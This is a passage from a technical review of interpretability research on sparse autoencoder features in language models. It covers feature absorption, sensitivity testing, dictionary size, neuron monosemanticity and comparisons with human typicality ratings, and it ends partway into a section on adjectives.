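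The researchers then looked for what decides whether a concept gets a feature. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. Common names nearly always had a feature and rare ones seldom did. A name had about an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that fired at least once in the sample. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so a name had an even chance if it appeared slightly less often than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

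A missing feature is therefore a sign that a name is rare, and hardly any evidence about typicality. The model may still represent the information because, as Templeton and colleagues point out, several features can identify something together. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York state would be enough to identify New York City.

### Watermelons and sensitivity

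When a feature fails to fire on text that fits its label, either the feature or the label could be at fault. Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by not using the label. They show a language model passages on which a feature fires, ask it for new passages of the same kind, and define the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages on which it fires.

A watermelon feature illustrates the method. The example passages cover the $600 price of a Densuke watermelon, the ingredients of a sorbet, a craving during pregnancy and Oklahoma's choice of state vegetable. They have little in common apart from watermelons, so a model that imitates them well has to keep the fruit and vary the rest. If the model writes ten new passages and the feature fires on seven, the feature's sensitivity is 0.7.

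In the full experiment, Tian and colleagues searched two million tokens of text for passages that activated each feature. They kept the ten strongest and another five drawn at random with a bias towards strong activations. Each passage was the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the 15 passages and wrote ten new ones. In early trials, the researchers had also given the writing model an automatic label for the feature, but this made its passages less likely to activate it. After reading samples, they thought the labels were sometimes too general. This informal evidence is what we would expect if labels often cover more than the features do.

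The researchers excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages. They also excluded any that failed to fire on more than a tenth of their own passages after shortening. Such a feature might need a longer context, so its failure to fire on new short passages would prove little. In SAEs trained on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the second rule alone removed about half the features from dictionaries of 65,000 and nearly four-fifths from dictionaries of a million. The results therefore apply to fairly common features that respond to short stretches of text.

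The most detailed results come from one SAE with a million features. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed both rules. Most of these had high sensitivity, but some features with good labels did not. Among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 for predicting activity, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

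Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some low scores will be bad luck. But if all 1,347 features really fired on 85% of such passages, chance would put about 13 of them at 0.5 or less, and almost certainly none at 0.2 or less. The actual counts were 82 and 23, too many for chance alone to explain. Still, about 94% of the well-labelled features scored above 0.5, so the fault affects a minority.

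The low scores could have come from bad imitations, so people judged 102 passages without knowing where each came from. They rated how closely each passage resembled several examples that activated a feature. The 102 passages were 62 imitations that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real activating passages, and 16 imitations written for some other feature. The judges rated 79% of the failed imitations "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. They rated only one of the 62 failed imitations "unrelated". The imitations written for other features all got one of the two lowest ratings, so the judges were not approving everything.

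With only 24 real passages, the difference between 79% and 83% could easily be due to chance. One of the judges was an author of the paper, although none of the judges could see which category a passage belonged to. The check suggests that the writing model did not cause most of the failures. A person who saw the watermelon passages, and then a new one that did not activate the feature, would usually be unable to say why it didn't.

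Features failed more often when few tokens came before the word that was supposed to activate them, and about 30% of the new passages had five or fewer. Tian and colleagues think this may account for three of the eight well-labelled features that scored zero.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with a million. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for how often features fired and when they tried different exclusion rules. It also appeared, with more noise, in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs. At any given size, SAEs that allowed more features to fire at once had higher average sensitivity.

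Feature splitting need not lower a feature's sensitivity, although it is an obvious possible cause. In one example of splitting, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. If a watermelon feature narrows to watermelon recipes, its activating passages will all be recipes, and so will the imitations of them, so the feature can still score 1. Sensitivity falls only when a feature has gaps that its activating passages don't show. Absorption can create such gaps, because the cases that a more specific feature has taken over don't appear among the general feature's examples.

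This also limits what the test can find. The writing model's instructions include "avoid introducing new types of variation not present in the example set". If a feature fires on garden birds but never on penguins, the imitations would all be about garden birds too, so its sensitivity could be 1 however low its recall for birds is. Sensitivity measures how reliably a feature fires on the kinds of examples it already covers, so a feature can have perfect sensitivity and still miss every untypical instance.

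A low score is also no evidence that a feature favours typical instances. The 82 well-labelled features missed passages that people could hardly distinguish from the ones they fired on. These misses seem unrelated to typicality, and a researcher who expected features to miss only atypical instances, such as penguins among birds, would not think to look for them.

### Checking features against annotated concepts

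To find a concept's atypical instances, a researcher needs a dataset in which someone has already labeled every instance, whether or not the feature activates on it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used image datasets in which people had labeled attributes such as a bird's striped belly. Their SAEs were trained on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2, so the results may not carry over to language.

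They compared the images on which each feature fired with the images that people had marked, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Then they let several features represent one attribute. Their procedure picks the feature that best matches the marked images, sets aside the images it covers, picks another feature for the rest, and stops when adding a feature no longer improves the group's F1. These groups consistently matched the annotations better than the best single feature did. So a feature named "striped belly" after its strongest images would often be only one of several features that together represent that attribute.

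In this procedure, a group of features counts as firing when any member fires. This works well when the SAE has split a concept into kinds, such as birds into songbirds and seabirds. It works less well for a concept like "striped belly" if one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies, because the group could then fire on stripes without a belly, or on a belly without stripes.

Larger dictionaries again caused problems. They offer more features to choose from, which raises the matching score even in an SAE with random weights, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted an untrained SAE's score. They also made pairs of synthetic images that differed in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. As dictionaries grew, the features matched the annotations better but tended to respond worse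 to these controlled changes. A feature may match "striped belly" in photographs because it responds to something that usually comes with striped bellies, and changing only the belly reveals this. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran a similar comparison on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Their labels came from a program instead of people. It generated sentences by rule, so the researchers knew each sentence's tense, voice (active or passive), sentiment and subject area. They found that features mostly carried information about only one of these concepts, but that concepts mostly depended on more than one feature. Adding features generally helped a simple classifier recognise a concept until it had about ten.

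So ten features could each be labeled "past tense" from their top examples, and fire only on past-tense sentences, while each missed some of those sentences. Mueller and colleagues also found that probes picked out the concepts considerably better than single SAE features did, unless two concepts almost always occurred together in the training data. They advise researchers to train a probe when they know in advance which concept they are looking for.

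These tests do count the instances that a feature misses, but both report averages over a whole concept without separating typical instances from atypical ones. In the language experiment, a program generated sentences to be in the past tense, so there were no borderline cases and probably few unusual ones.

### Do neurons have one job each?

The standard reason for training SAEs was that a model's own neurons seemed impossible to name. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this picture was mostly wrong. Neurons in current language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata examined each direction separately, as a half-neuron. In preliminary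 audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of half-neurons had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata could not yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

The percentages depend on how far down the list of activations one reads. A neuron whose strongest activations are about the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata treats these offshoots as part of one job, and argues that neurons acquire them by growing during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These inputs are related by what Wittgenstein called family resemblance. Cammarata acknowledges that whether such a neuron has one job or three is partly a matter of definition.

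Reading only the top examples can also make a neuron look more muddled than it is. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes how Cammarata revisited a famous neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars, and traced its response to a V shape that they share. If that is right, the neuron detects the shape rather than cats, and would presumably miss a cat seen from behind. The article also quotes doubters. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

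Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, reached a compatible result in November 2026 using a different method. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic label based on when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

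The 90% and the 1% both describe what a neuron does when it is active, so neither measures recall. A neuron that fired only on emperor penguins would have one clear function but would miss nearly every bird. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested descriptions on text and found that a model given a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which seldom contains the near misses and unusual instances on which a description is most likely to fail.

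Tigges and colleagues offer a better defence of naming features after their strongest examples. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations, a label that describes those activations covers most of what affects the predictions. This is a fair reply to the worry about steam engines in the Titanic neuron. But it doesn't help with instances on which a neuron never fires strongly, and a small average rise in error could still hide a large rise on some rare kind of text.

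Shone and Dunlap came closer to measuring coverage in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A detector can do worse by missing harmful texts or by flagging harmless ones, so we can't tell from the ranking alone how much the neurons missed.

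## Words beginning with S: a sharp category with unexpected gaps

The category of words beginning with S has an exact definition and no borderline members, unlike furniture, where people disagree about whether bookends count. If a feature labelled "starts with S" does not activate on "short", the problem is therefore in the feature or its label, not in a vague concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested first-letter features in hundreds of SAEs and found such gaps in every one.

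### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace one general feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found two features for words beginning with L, one for lowercase l and one for capital L. This split does little harm because both features are easy to find and their strongest examples show what each one covers.

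Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in a toy model where they knew the true features. They chose four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and made each input by summing the directions that were on. The first direction was on in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the directions switched on independently, an SAE with four features learned one feature for each direction.

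The only change in the next experiment was that the second direction, still present in 5% of inputs, now occurred only together with the first. This made the first direction a parent, like "starts with S", and the second its child, like "short". After training on these inputs, the parent feature fired only when the child was absent. The child feature fired whenever the child was present, and its decoder direction had become a mixture of the parent and child directions.

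The penalty on active features explains why. Call the parent direction $p$ and the child direction $c$, so that an input containing both is $p + c$. An SAE can rebuild this input in two ways:

$$1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first way uses two features, each with an activation of 1. The second uses a single feature whose direction is the merged vector, scaled to length 1. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, but a fixed penalty per active feature totals $2\lambda$ for the first and $\lambda$ for the second. An L1 penalty totals $2\lambda$ for the first and about $1.41\lambda$ for the second. The parent feature can stay inactive on $p + c$ if its encoder direction is $p - c$, which gives a score of 1 when the parent occurs alone and 0 when the child is also present.

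Chanin and colleagues also proved that training can reach this solution gradually. They represented the degree of absorption as a number from 0 to 1 and showed that, as it rises, the reconstruction stays perfect while the L1 penalty falls steadily. The penalty falls faster when the child occurs more often.

Of 1,000 such inputs, 250 contain the parent, and 50 of those also contain the child. Without absorption, the two features fire 300 times in total. With absorption, the parent feature fires only on the 200 inputs that contain the parent without the child, and the child feature fires on the other 50, so the total falls by a sixth. The parent feature's precision is still 100%, but its recall drops to 80%. Reading the texts that activate it wouldn't reveal the 50 misses, because all 200 are correct.

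Here the parent direction is equally strong in all 250 inputs, so this problem differs from the one in which a penguin sentence projects too weakly onto a bird direction to justify activating a feature.

Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy either. When the researchers let the child occur without the parent 5% of the time, the parent feature still fired on inputs containing both, but with an activity of 0.67 instead of 1. They call this partial absorption. They also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty but fixes the average number of active features per input, so merging two directions frees a place for another feature.

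An SAE could also avoid specific features altogether and use only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when that would be cheaper. Suppose $k$ children of the same parent are present at once, and each adds something of its own with squared length $\alpha^2$. Using only the parent feature costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$, and using a feature for each child costs $k\lambda$. The parent is cheaper if

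$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

The formula predicted the crossover to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings. The paper uses "absorption" for the case where the parent replaces the children, which is the reverse of the meaning here. When only one child is present, the parent can never be the better option, because both options use one feature and the parent leaves an error of $\alpha^2$. Only one word is present at a time, so on "short" a feature for "short" will always do better than a feature for S used alone, provided the dictionary has room for it.

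### The word that the S feature missed

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations at that last word, keeping a fifth of the words for testing. Then they searched Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs Google DeepMind had released for the model, for the feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's. Usually one or two features stood out clearly.

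None of the SAEs matched the probes on F1. SAEs with few active features per word tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many active features had the reverse.

In one SAE with about 16,000 features, the S feature had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the S probe classified "short" correctly and the model could name its first letter. A different feature fired on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction was about a fifth as aligned with the probe as the S feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S feature does on other words, so it added roughly the same amount of the probe's direction.

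Two interventions showed that the model relied on this. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, the model's preference for answering S over other letters fell sharply, far more than when they switched off any other feature. After they removed the S component from the "short" feature's direction, switching the feature off made no significant difference. So the "short" feature carried the information that the word begins with S, although anyone labelling it from its strongest examples would call it "short". The language model represented the word's first letter well, and the gap arose in the SAE.

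Finding a more specific feature nearby is not enough to diagnose absorption, for instance when a noun's feature stops firing because someone has added an adjective. The specific feature also has to carry the general feature's direction. The absorption rate that Chanin and colleagues defined therefore counts a word only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The probe classifies the word correctly.
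- The letter's main features, including any that result from splitting, are all silent.
- One other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's answer, and its direction is at least slightly aligned with the probe's.

The rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It probably understates how common absorption is, since it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several features. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so switching off features at the word itself has little effect.

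Absorption rates varied widely between letters and were higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

### How SAEBench measures absorption

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran eight tests, including one for absorption, on more than 200 SAEs. Their version of the absorption test measures how much of the probe's direction each feature supplies instead of switching features off, so it works at every layer and can detect partial absorption.

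Suppose the model's activations for "short" extend 10 units along the S direction. The main S features supply 2 units and other features supply 6. The absorption score is the other features' share of what the SAE supplies, 6 out of 8, or 0.75. The score is 1 if only the other features contribute and 0 if the main features supply all 10 units. The SAE's overall score is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly.

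An average of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that the main features miss 30% of words. A main feature that fires weakly on "short" still detects it, but the word adds to the absorption score. The default settings also count any other feature that has a positive overlap with the letter direction, so some of the score may come from chance overlaps. For an SAE trained on the language model Mistral-7B, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports an average absorption score of 66.1%, but full absorption on only 17.0% of words. In full absorption, all the main features fall below the firing threshold and another feature makes up a substantial part.

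Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption in SAEs that had more features active at once. Absorption got worse with larger dictionaries in every design they tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, a design meant to prevent it.

Both measures use words drawn from the model's vocabulary, so "short" counts no more than a rare word. But "short" is common in ordinary text, so a feature that misses it will have lower recall there than on the vocabulary test.

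### Common instances may be the ones that go missing

If absorption saves more when the child occurs often, it should affect common kinds of instance most. These are also the most likely to have their own features, as Templeton and colleagues found with names, and a word can't be absorbed without a feature of its own.

With birds, absorption would produce the opposite of a feature that covers only prototypes. An SAE is more likely to have a feature for robins than one for titmice, so its general bird feature might fire on titmice but not on robins. As dictionaries grow and rarer birds get their own features, the general feature should start to miss those as well, which fits the finding that larger dictionaries have more absorption.

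The published examples agree with this prediction but are too few to establish it. "Short" is an everyday word. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) provides two more examples, from SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on female names including Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. An SAE that small is unlikely to have a feature for a single name unless the name is very common in the stories.

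The researchers chose all three words as illustrations, though, and did not compare the frequency of absorbed and unabsorbed words. Chanin and colleagues describe the missed words as seemingly arbitrary. We can therefore only infer from the mechanism that absorption mainly removes common instances. Concluding that it removes typical ones takes a further step, since common things are not always typical.

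If the inference is right, a bird feature could fire reliably on hawks but miss penguins, which project weakly onto its direction, and robins, which another feature has absorbed. A "deception" feature might not fire on phishing emails if they are common enough in the training text to have their own feature. A developer who assumed the feature would detect obvious deceptions, and tested it only on unusual ones, would not discover this failure.

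### Counting the child features too

A defender of SAEs could reply that the concept is still covered, but by more than one feature. This is true in the toy model, where each of the parent's 250 instances activates at least one of the two features and nothing else activates either, so together they have perfect precision and recall.

With real features, assembling a group that covers every word beginning with a given letter is hard. Chanin and colleagues measured how well a classifier could recognise a letter as they gave it more features, up to 15. For L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 because it covered the other half of the split, and each later one added less than 0.01. For N, no extra feature added as much as 0.01. Such small gains are what one would expect if each absorbing feature restores only one word and its variants, in which case complete coverage might take as many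 extra features as there are absorbed words. Finding those features also requires a probe trained on labelled words, and that probe is already a better detector than the group.

Dalili and Mahdavi built groups into the SAE instead of assembling them afterwards. Their design, SASA, has 4,096 groups of six directions each, with 20 groups active at a time. Using more directions within an active group does not count toward that limit. One group can therefore represent both that a word is a weekday and which weekday it is, whereas an ordinary SAE would tend to use several features.

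On GPT-2 Small, SASA had an average absorption score of 23.9%, compared with 46.4% for the best of three ordinary SAE designs, across ten families of concepts such as weekdays, countries, colours and animals. The comparison favours SASA somewhat, because it scores a whole group of six directions against individual features. Group size clearly matters, since SASA's score rose to 43.4% with groups of only two directions. But even with six, other groups accounted for nearly a quarter of what the SAE represented about a family.

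In a second test, a classifier had to identify which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, using at most six directions from each design. It was right 86.2% of the time with one SASA group, against 68.9% with the best ordinary SAE. So a well-chosen group holds more of a concept than the same number of separate features.

SASA also reduced full absorption on first letters to 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary SAE. But it rebuilt the activations a little less faithfully. GPT-2 kept 98.7% of its predictive performance when run on SASA's rebuilt activations, compared with 99.7% for the best ordinary design. SASA's groups were also harder to describe. Descriptions predicted their activity with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for ordinary features. One group responded to days, months, years and seasons, so even if it caught every weekday, it would be a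 poor detector of weekdays in particular.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep the general feature whole. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with about 65,000 features to reconstruct the activations separately from its first 2,048 features, its first 6,144, its first 14,336, its first 30,720 and the full set. The training loss is the sum of the errors from all five reconstructions.

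Suppose the smallest dictionary in the toy model contains the parent feature but not the child feature. If the parent feature fires on $p + c$, the smallest reconstruction has a squared error of 1, from the missing child. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. Absorption therefore makes the smallest reconstruction worse, even if it helps the full dictionary. This protection is incomplete, because a very common child might also have its feature among the first 2,048, where nothing in the loss prevents absorption.

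Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features in each. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one feature per letter, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. A Matryoshka SAE they trained on the children's stories had separate features for Lily and Sue, and its general female-name feature did not have the gaps.

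The Matryoshka SAE's drawbacks were modest: it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in artificial data whose true features are known. Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features best, despite poor reconstruction.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs may depend on the model. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK, not Matryoshka, had the least full absorption on first letters among the ordinary SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns on absorption and several other tests in another small model, Pythia-160M, and suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly.

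Newer designs have not clearly overtaken Matryoshka SAEs on absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in an explicit hierarchy and does about as well on absorption and splitting. In the same tests, matching-pursuit SAEs, which select features one after another, did significantly worse than TopK. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) address a different weakness of Matryoshka SAEs, whose features vary between training runs. They repeatedly retrained an SAE around its most useful features until they had a stable core of 197. Reusing that core improved several SAEBench scores.

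If two such designs score nearly the same, another training run could easily reverse their order, but a drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is probably too large to be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and found that only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the variants. The audit did not include the absorption test.

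## Birds, furniture and yellow shovels: features compared with human judgement

First-letter tests have an exact answer key but no typicality ratings. Psychologists have collected these ratings for birds, furniture and many other everyday categories since the 1970s, so researchers can check whether a language model's internal representations match people's judgements.

### Grouping words as people do

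In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized three classic sets of human ratings, two by Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), which together contain 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these ratings with more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

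They took static embeddings and activations from each model. A static embedding is the list of numbers that the input layer stores for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it is the same in every sentence. Activations come from later layers and depend on the context, so the researchers put each word into the sentence "This is a [word]." and averaged the activations over the word's tokens.

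They first asked whether words that people put in one category lie close together in the model. An algorithm called k-means sorted the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, placing each item with the nearest cluster centre. The researchers then compared the clusters with the human categories, using adjusted mutual information (AMI). One common version is:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E}{\max(H_{\text{human}}, H_{\text{model}}) - E}$$

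$I$ is how much information, in bits, an item's cluster gives about its human category. $E$ is the average $I$ for random clusters of the same sizes, and each $H$ is the information in one grouping. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0.

AMI is stricter than a percentage of correct answers. Suppose four birds and four pieces of furniture form two perfect clusters, and then one bird swaps places with one chair. Six of the eight items are still in the right cluster, but $I$ falls from 1 bit to 0.189. $E$ is 0.115 and the larger $H$ is 1, so the AMI is only 0.08.

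AMI averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, a fairly good match, and every model beat chance. Size mattered little. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

Shani and colleagues also report an average of about 0.45 for static embeddings, but this figure is doubtful because their own breakdown by dataset has no static score above 0.29, and most are below 0.1. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the analysis on eight models with a slightly different clustering algorithm. They got between 0.06 and 0.12 for static embeddings, and between 0.30 and 0.49 at the best layers. So models seem to group words much as people do, but mainly after they have processed the words in a sentence.

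### Typicality within a category

Shani and colleagues found much less agreement about which members of a category are typical. They measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of these similarities with the order of people's ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. (The captions of the paper's tables describe similarity to the centre of a cluster instead, so it is not entirely clear which comparison produced the numbers.)

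These are some of the correlations for static embeddings:

| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

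The last three are decoder models, which learn to predict the next token and include the models behind chatbots. Most decoder models scored below 0.15, a correlation at which one ranking accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. BERT's 0.38, which the paper quotes in its main text, comes from the smallest dataset. The layers that grouped words best usually did even worse on typicality. For example, at the layer where BERT grouped words best, its correlation on the 48 items was −0.12.

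Word2Vec, from 2013, learns little more than which words appear near which others, yet it did better than any decoder model. Ordinary text therefore contains a good deal of information about typicality. A model with 70 billion parameters probably learned this information too, but in a form that doesn't show up as similarity between the static embeddings of an item and its category name.

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that models compress concepts efficiently but lose nuance that people keep. They score each grouping by adding the bits needed to say which cluster an item is in to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster. The models' clusters always get lower, and so better, scores than the human categories. But the models' clusters come from k-means, which is designed to minimise the second quantity. In a model's own space, they will almost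 always be tighter than human categories, so at least part of this result follows from the method.

### Sets of active features

SAE features might do better than raw activations, since researchers value them for being easier to interpret. Bolik and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and five sizes of Gemma 3. For each word, they recorded which features fired on its tokens in "This is a [word]." They measured how much two words' feature sets overlap using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If 40 features fire on "bird", 50 fire on "robin" and 10 fire on both, the two words activate 80 different features, and their similarity is 10/80, or 0.125.

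The researchers first checked whether texts with overlapping features had similar content. Among 30,000 snippets of ordinary text, those with similar sets of features often shared a subject, such as political conferences.

Feature sets matched human categories about as well as raw activations did in the Gemma models, but clearly worse in some others. For Llama, the best adjusted mutual information (AMI) was 0.30 with features and 0.43 with activations. The overlap between an item's features and those of its category name was nearly unrelated to people's typicality ratings, with correlations near zero for most categories in every model and with every kind of SAE.

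Crimes were an exception, with unusually strong correlations whose direction differed between models. Any single category is weak evidence, though, because short lists give noisy results. With six items, the number per category in Rosch's 1973 study, a correlation of 0.45 in either direction is only one standard deviation from zero. The pattern across all the categories is better evidence, and it shows no consistent tendency to rank typical members, such as robins, above atypical ones, such as penguins.

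Feature overlap agreed fairly well with cosine similarity between the model's activations at the same layer. This is partly to be expected, because the SAE is trained to reconstruct those activations. But it suggests that most of the disagreement with human judgement was already present in the activations. By contrast, when the S feature missed "short", the model had represented the first letter well and the SAE introduced the error.

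### Why overlap with "bird" is a poor test of a bird feature

These results don't show that a "bird" feature would be as likely to fire on a penguin as on a robin, because neither study looked at a bird feature. Both compared whole words, and a single feature has little influence on that comparison.

Suppose again that 40 features fire on "bird" and 50 on "robin", with 10 in common. Suppose also that 30 features fire on "penguin", including the same 10. The penguin's similarity to "bird" is 10/60, or 0.167, which is higher than the robin's 0.125 only because fewer features fire on "penguin" but not on "bird". If the one feature that detects birds stopped firing on "penguin", that would be the most important failure, but the similarity would fall only to 9/60, or 0.15, and the penguin would still rank above the robin.

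Cosine similarity has the same weakness. The activations for "penguin" carry information about Antarctica, swimming, and the word's spelling and part of speech, any of which can raise or lower their similarity to the activations for "bird". Robins and penguins could therefore get the same score on a direction that separates birds from everything else, even if their overall similarities to "bird" differed widely.

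*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) suggests a better place to look for typicality. It analyses networks that learn which attributes belong to which things. These networks develop axes that separate categories, such as birds from fish, and the theory defines an item's typicality as its position along the axis. Sparrows lie further towards the bird end than penguins because they have more of the attributes common among birds, which is also how Rosch and Mervis explained typicality ratings. If language models work in a similar way, typicality should appear along a direction for the category, and measuring similarity to the word "bird" may miss it.

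*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) derived sparse dimensions from people's judgements of objects instead of from a model's activations. Objects' similarity to their category's average had a median correlation of 0.55 with typicality ratings, so descriptions with only a few active dimensions can still preserve information about typicality. The source of the dimensions probably matters, and comparing objects with a category's average instead of its name may matter too.

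The direct test would be to choose a bird feature, write many sentences about each bird on Rosch's list, and see whether the feature fires less often on the less typical birds. A search of recent preprints found no study that did this for any category. The materials for the test are all public, since Shani and colleagues released the ratings and anyone can download SAEs for several of these models.

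Klotz and colleagues, who matched features to attributes and objects in annotated images, came closer than most to testing this. The images that most strongly activated their best-matching feature for the object category "sports ball" were all about tennis. Such a feature might miss bowling balls and fire on an empty tennis court. But the annotations record only whether an image contains a sports ball, not how typical the ball is, so the data cannot show whether the feature is more likely to miss less typical balls.

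### What happens when the shovel is yellow

Bolik and colleagues ran a second experiment without typicality ratings. They reasoned that a yellow shovel is still fully a shovel. If features stand for separate properties, the features that fire on "shovel" should also fire on "yellow shovel", along with some features for yellow.

SAEs can, in principle, represent a combination using the features they use for its parts. In one test, SAEs were trained on artificial activations made by adding together known directions. When two directions were present at once, the active features were nearly the same as those for each direction alone, taken together, as long as the SAE had enough features.

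For the real models, they wrote 200 sequences that began with a bare noun and added up to five adjectives, mostly for colour, size or condition. They compared the features that fired on the noun itself in "This is a shovel." and in the longer versions. The loss rate is the share of the original features that no longer fire:

$$R_k = \frac{\text{features active on the bare noun but silent after } k \text{ adjectives}}{\text{features active on the bare noun}}$$

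If 100 features fire on "shovel" and 35 of them don't fire on "yellow shovel", the loss rate is 35%. Typical loss rates were between 20% and 60%. They rose by roughly 20 percentage points as the number of adjectives increased from one to five, and the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. Losses were also greater in deeper layers, where a single adjective often stopped about half the features from firing.

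Some loss of features was inevitable in GPT-2 because its SAEs use the TopK design. This design fixes the number of features active on each token, so every new feature has to displace an old one. The other designs in the study don't fix the number for a single token.

#### Were the features active earlier?

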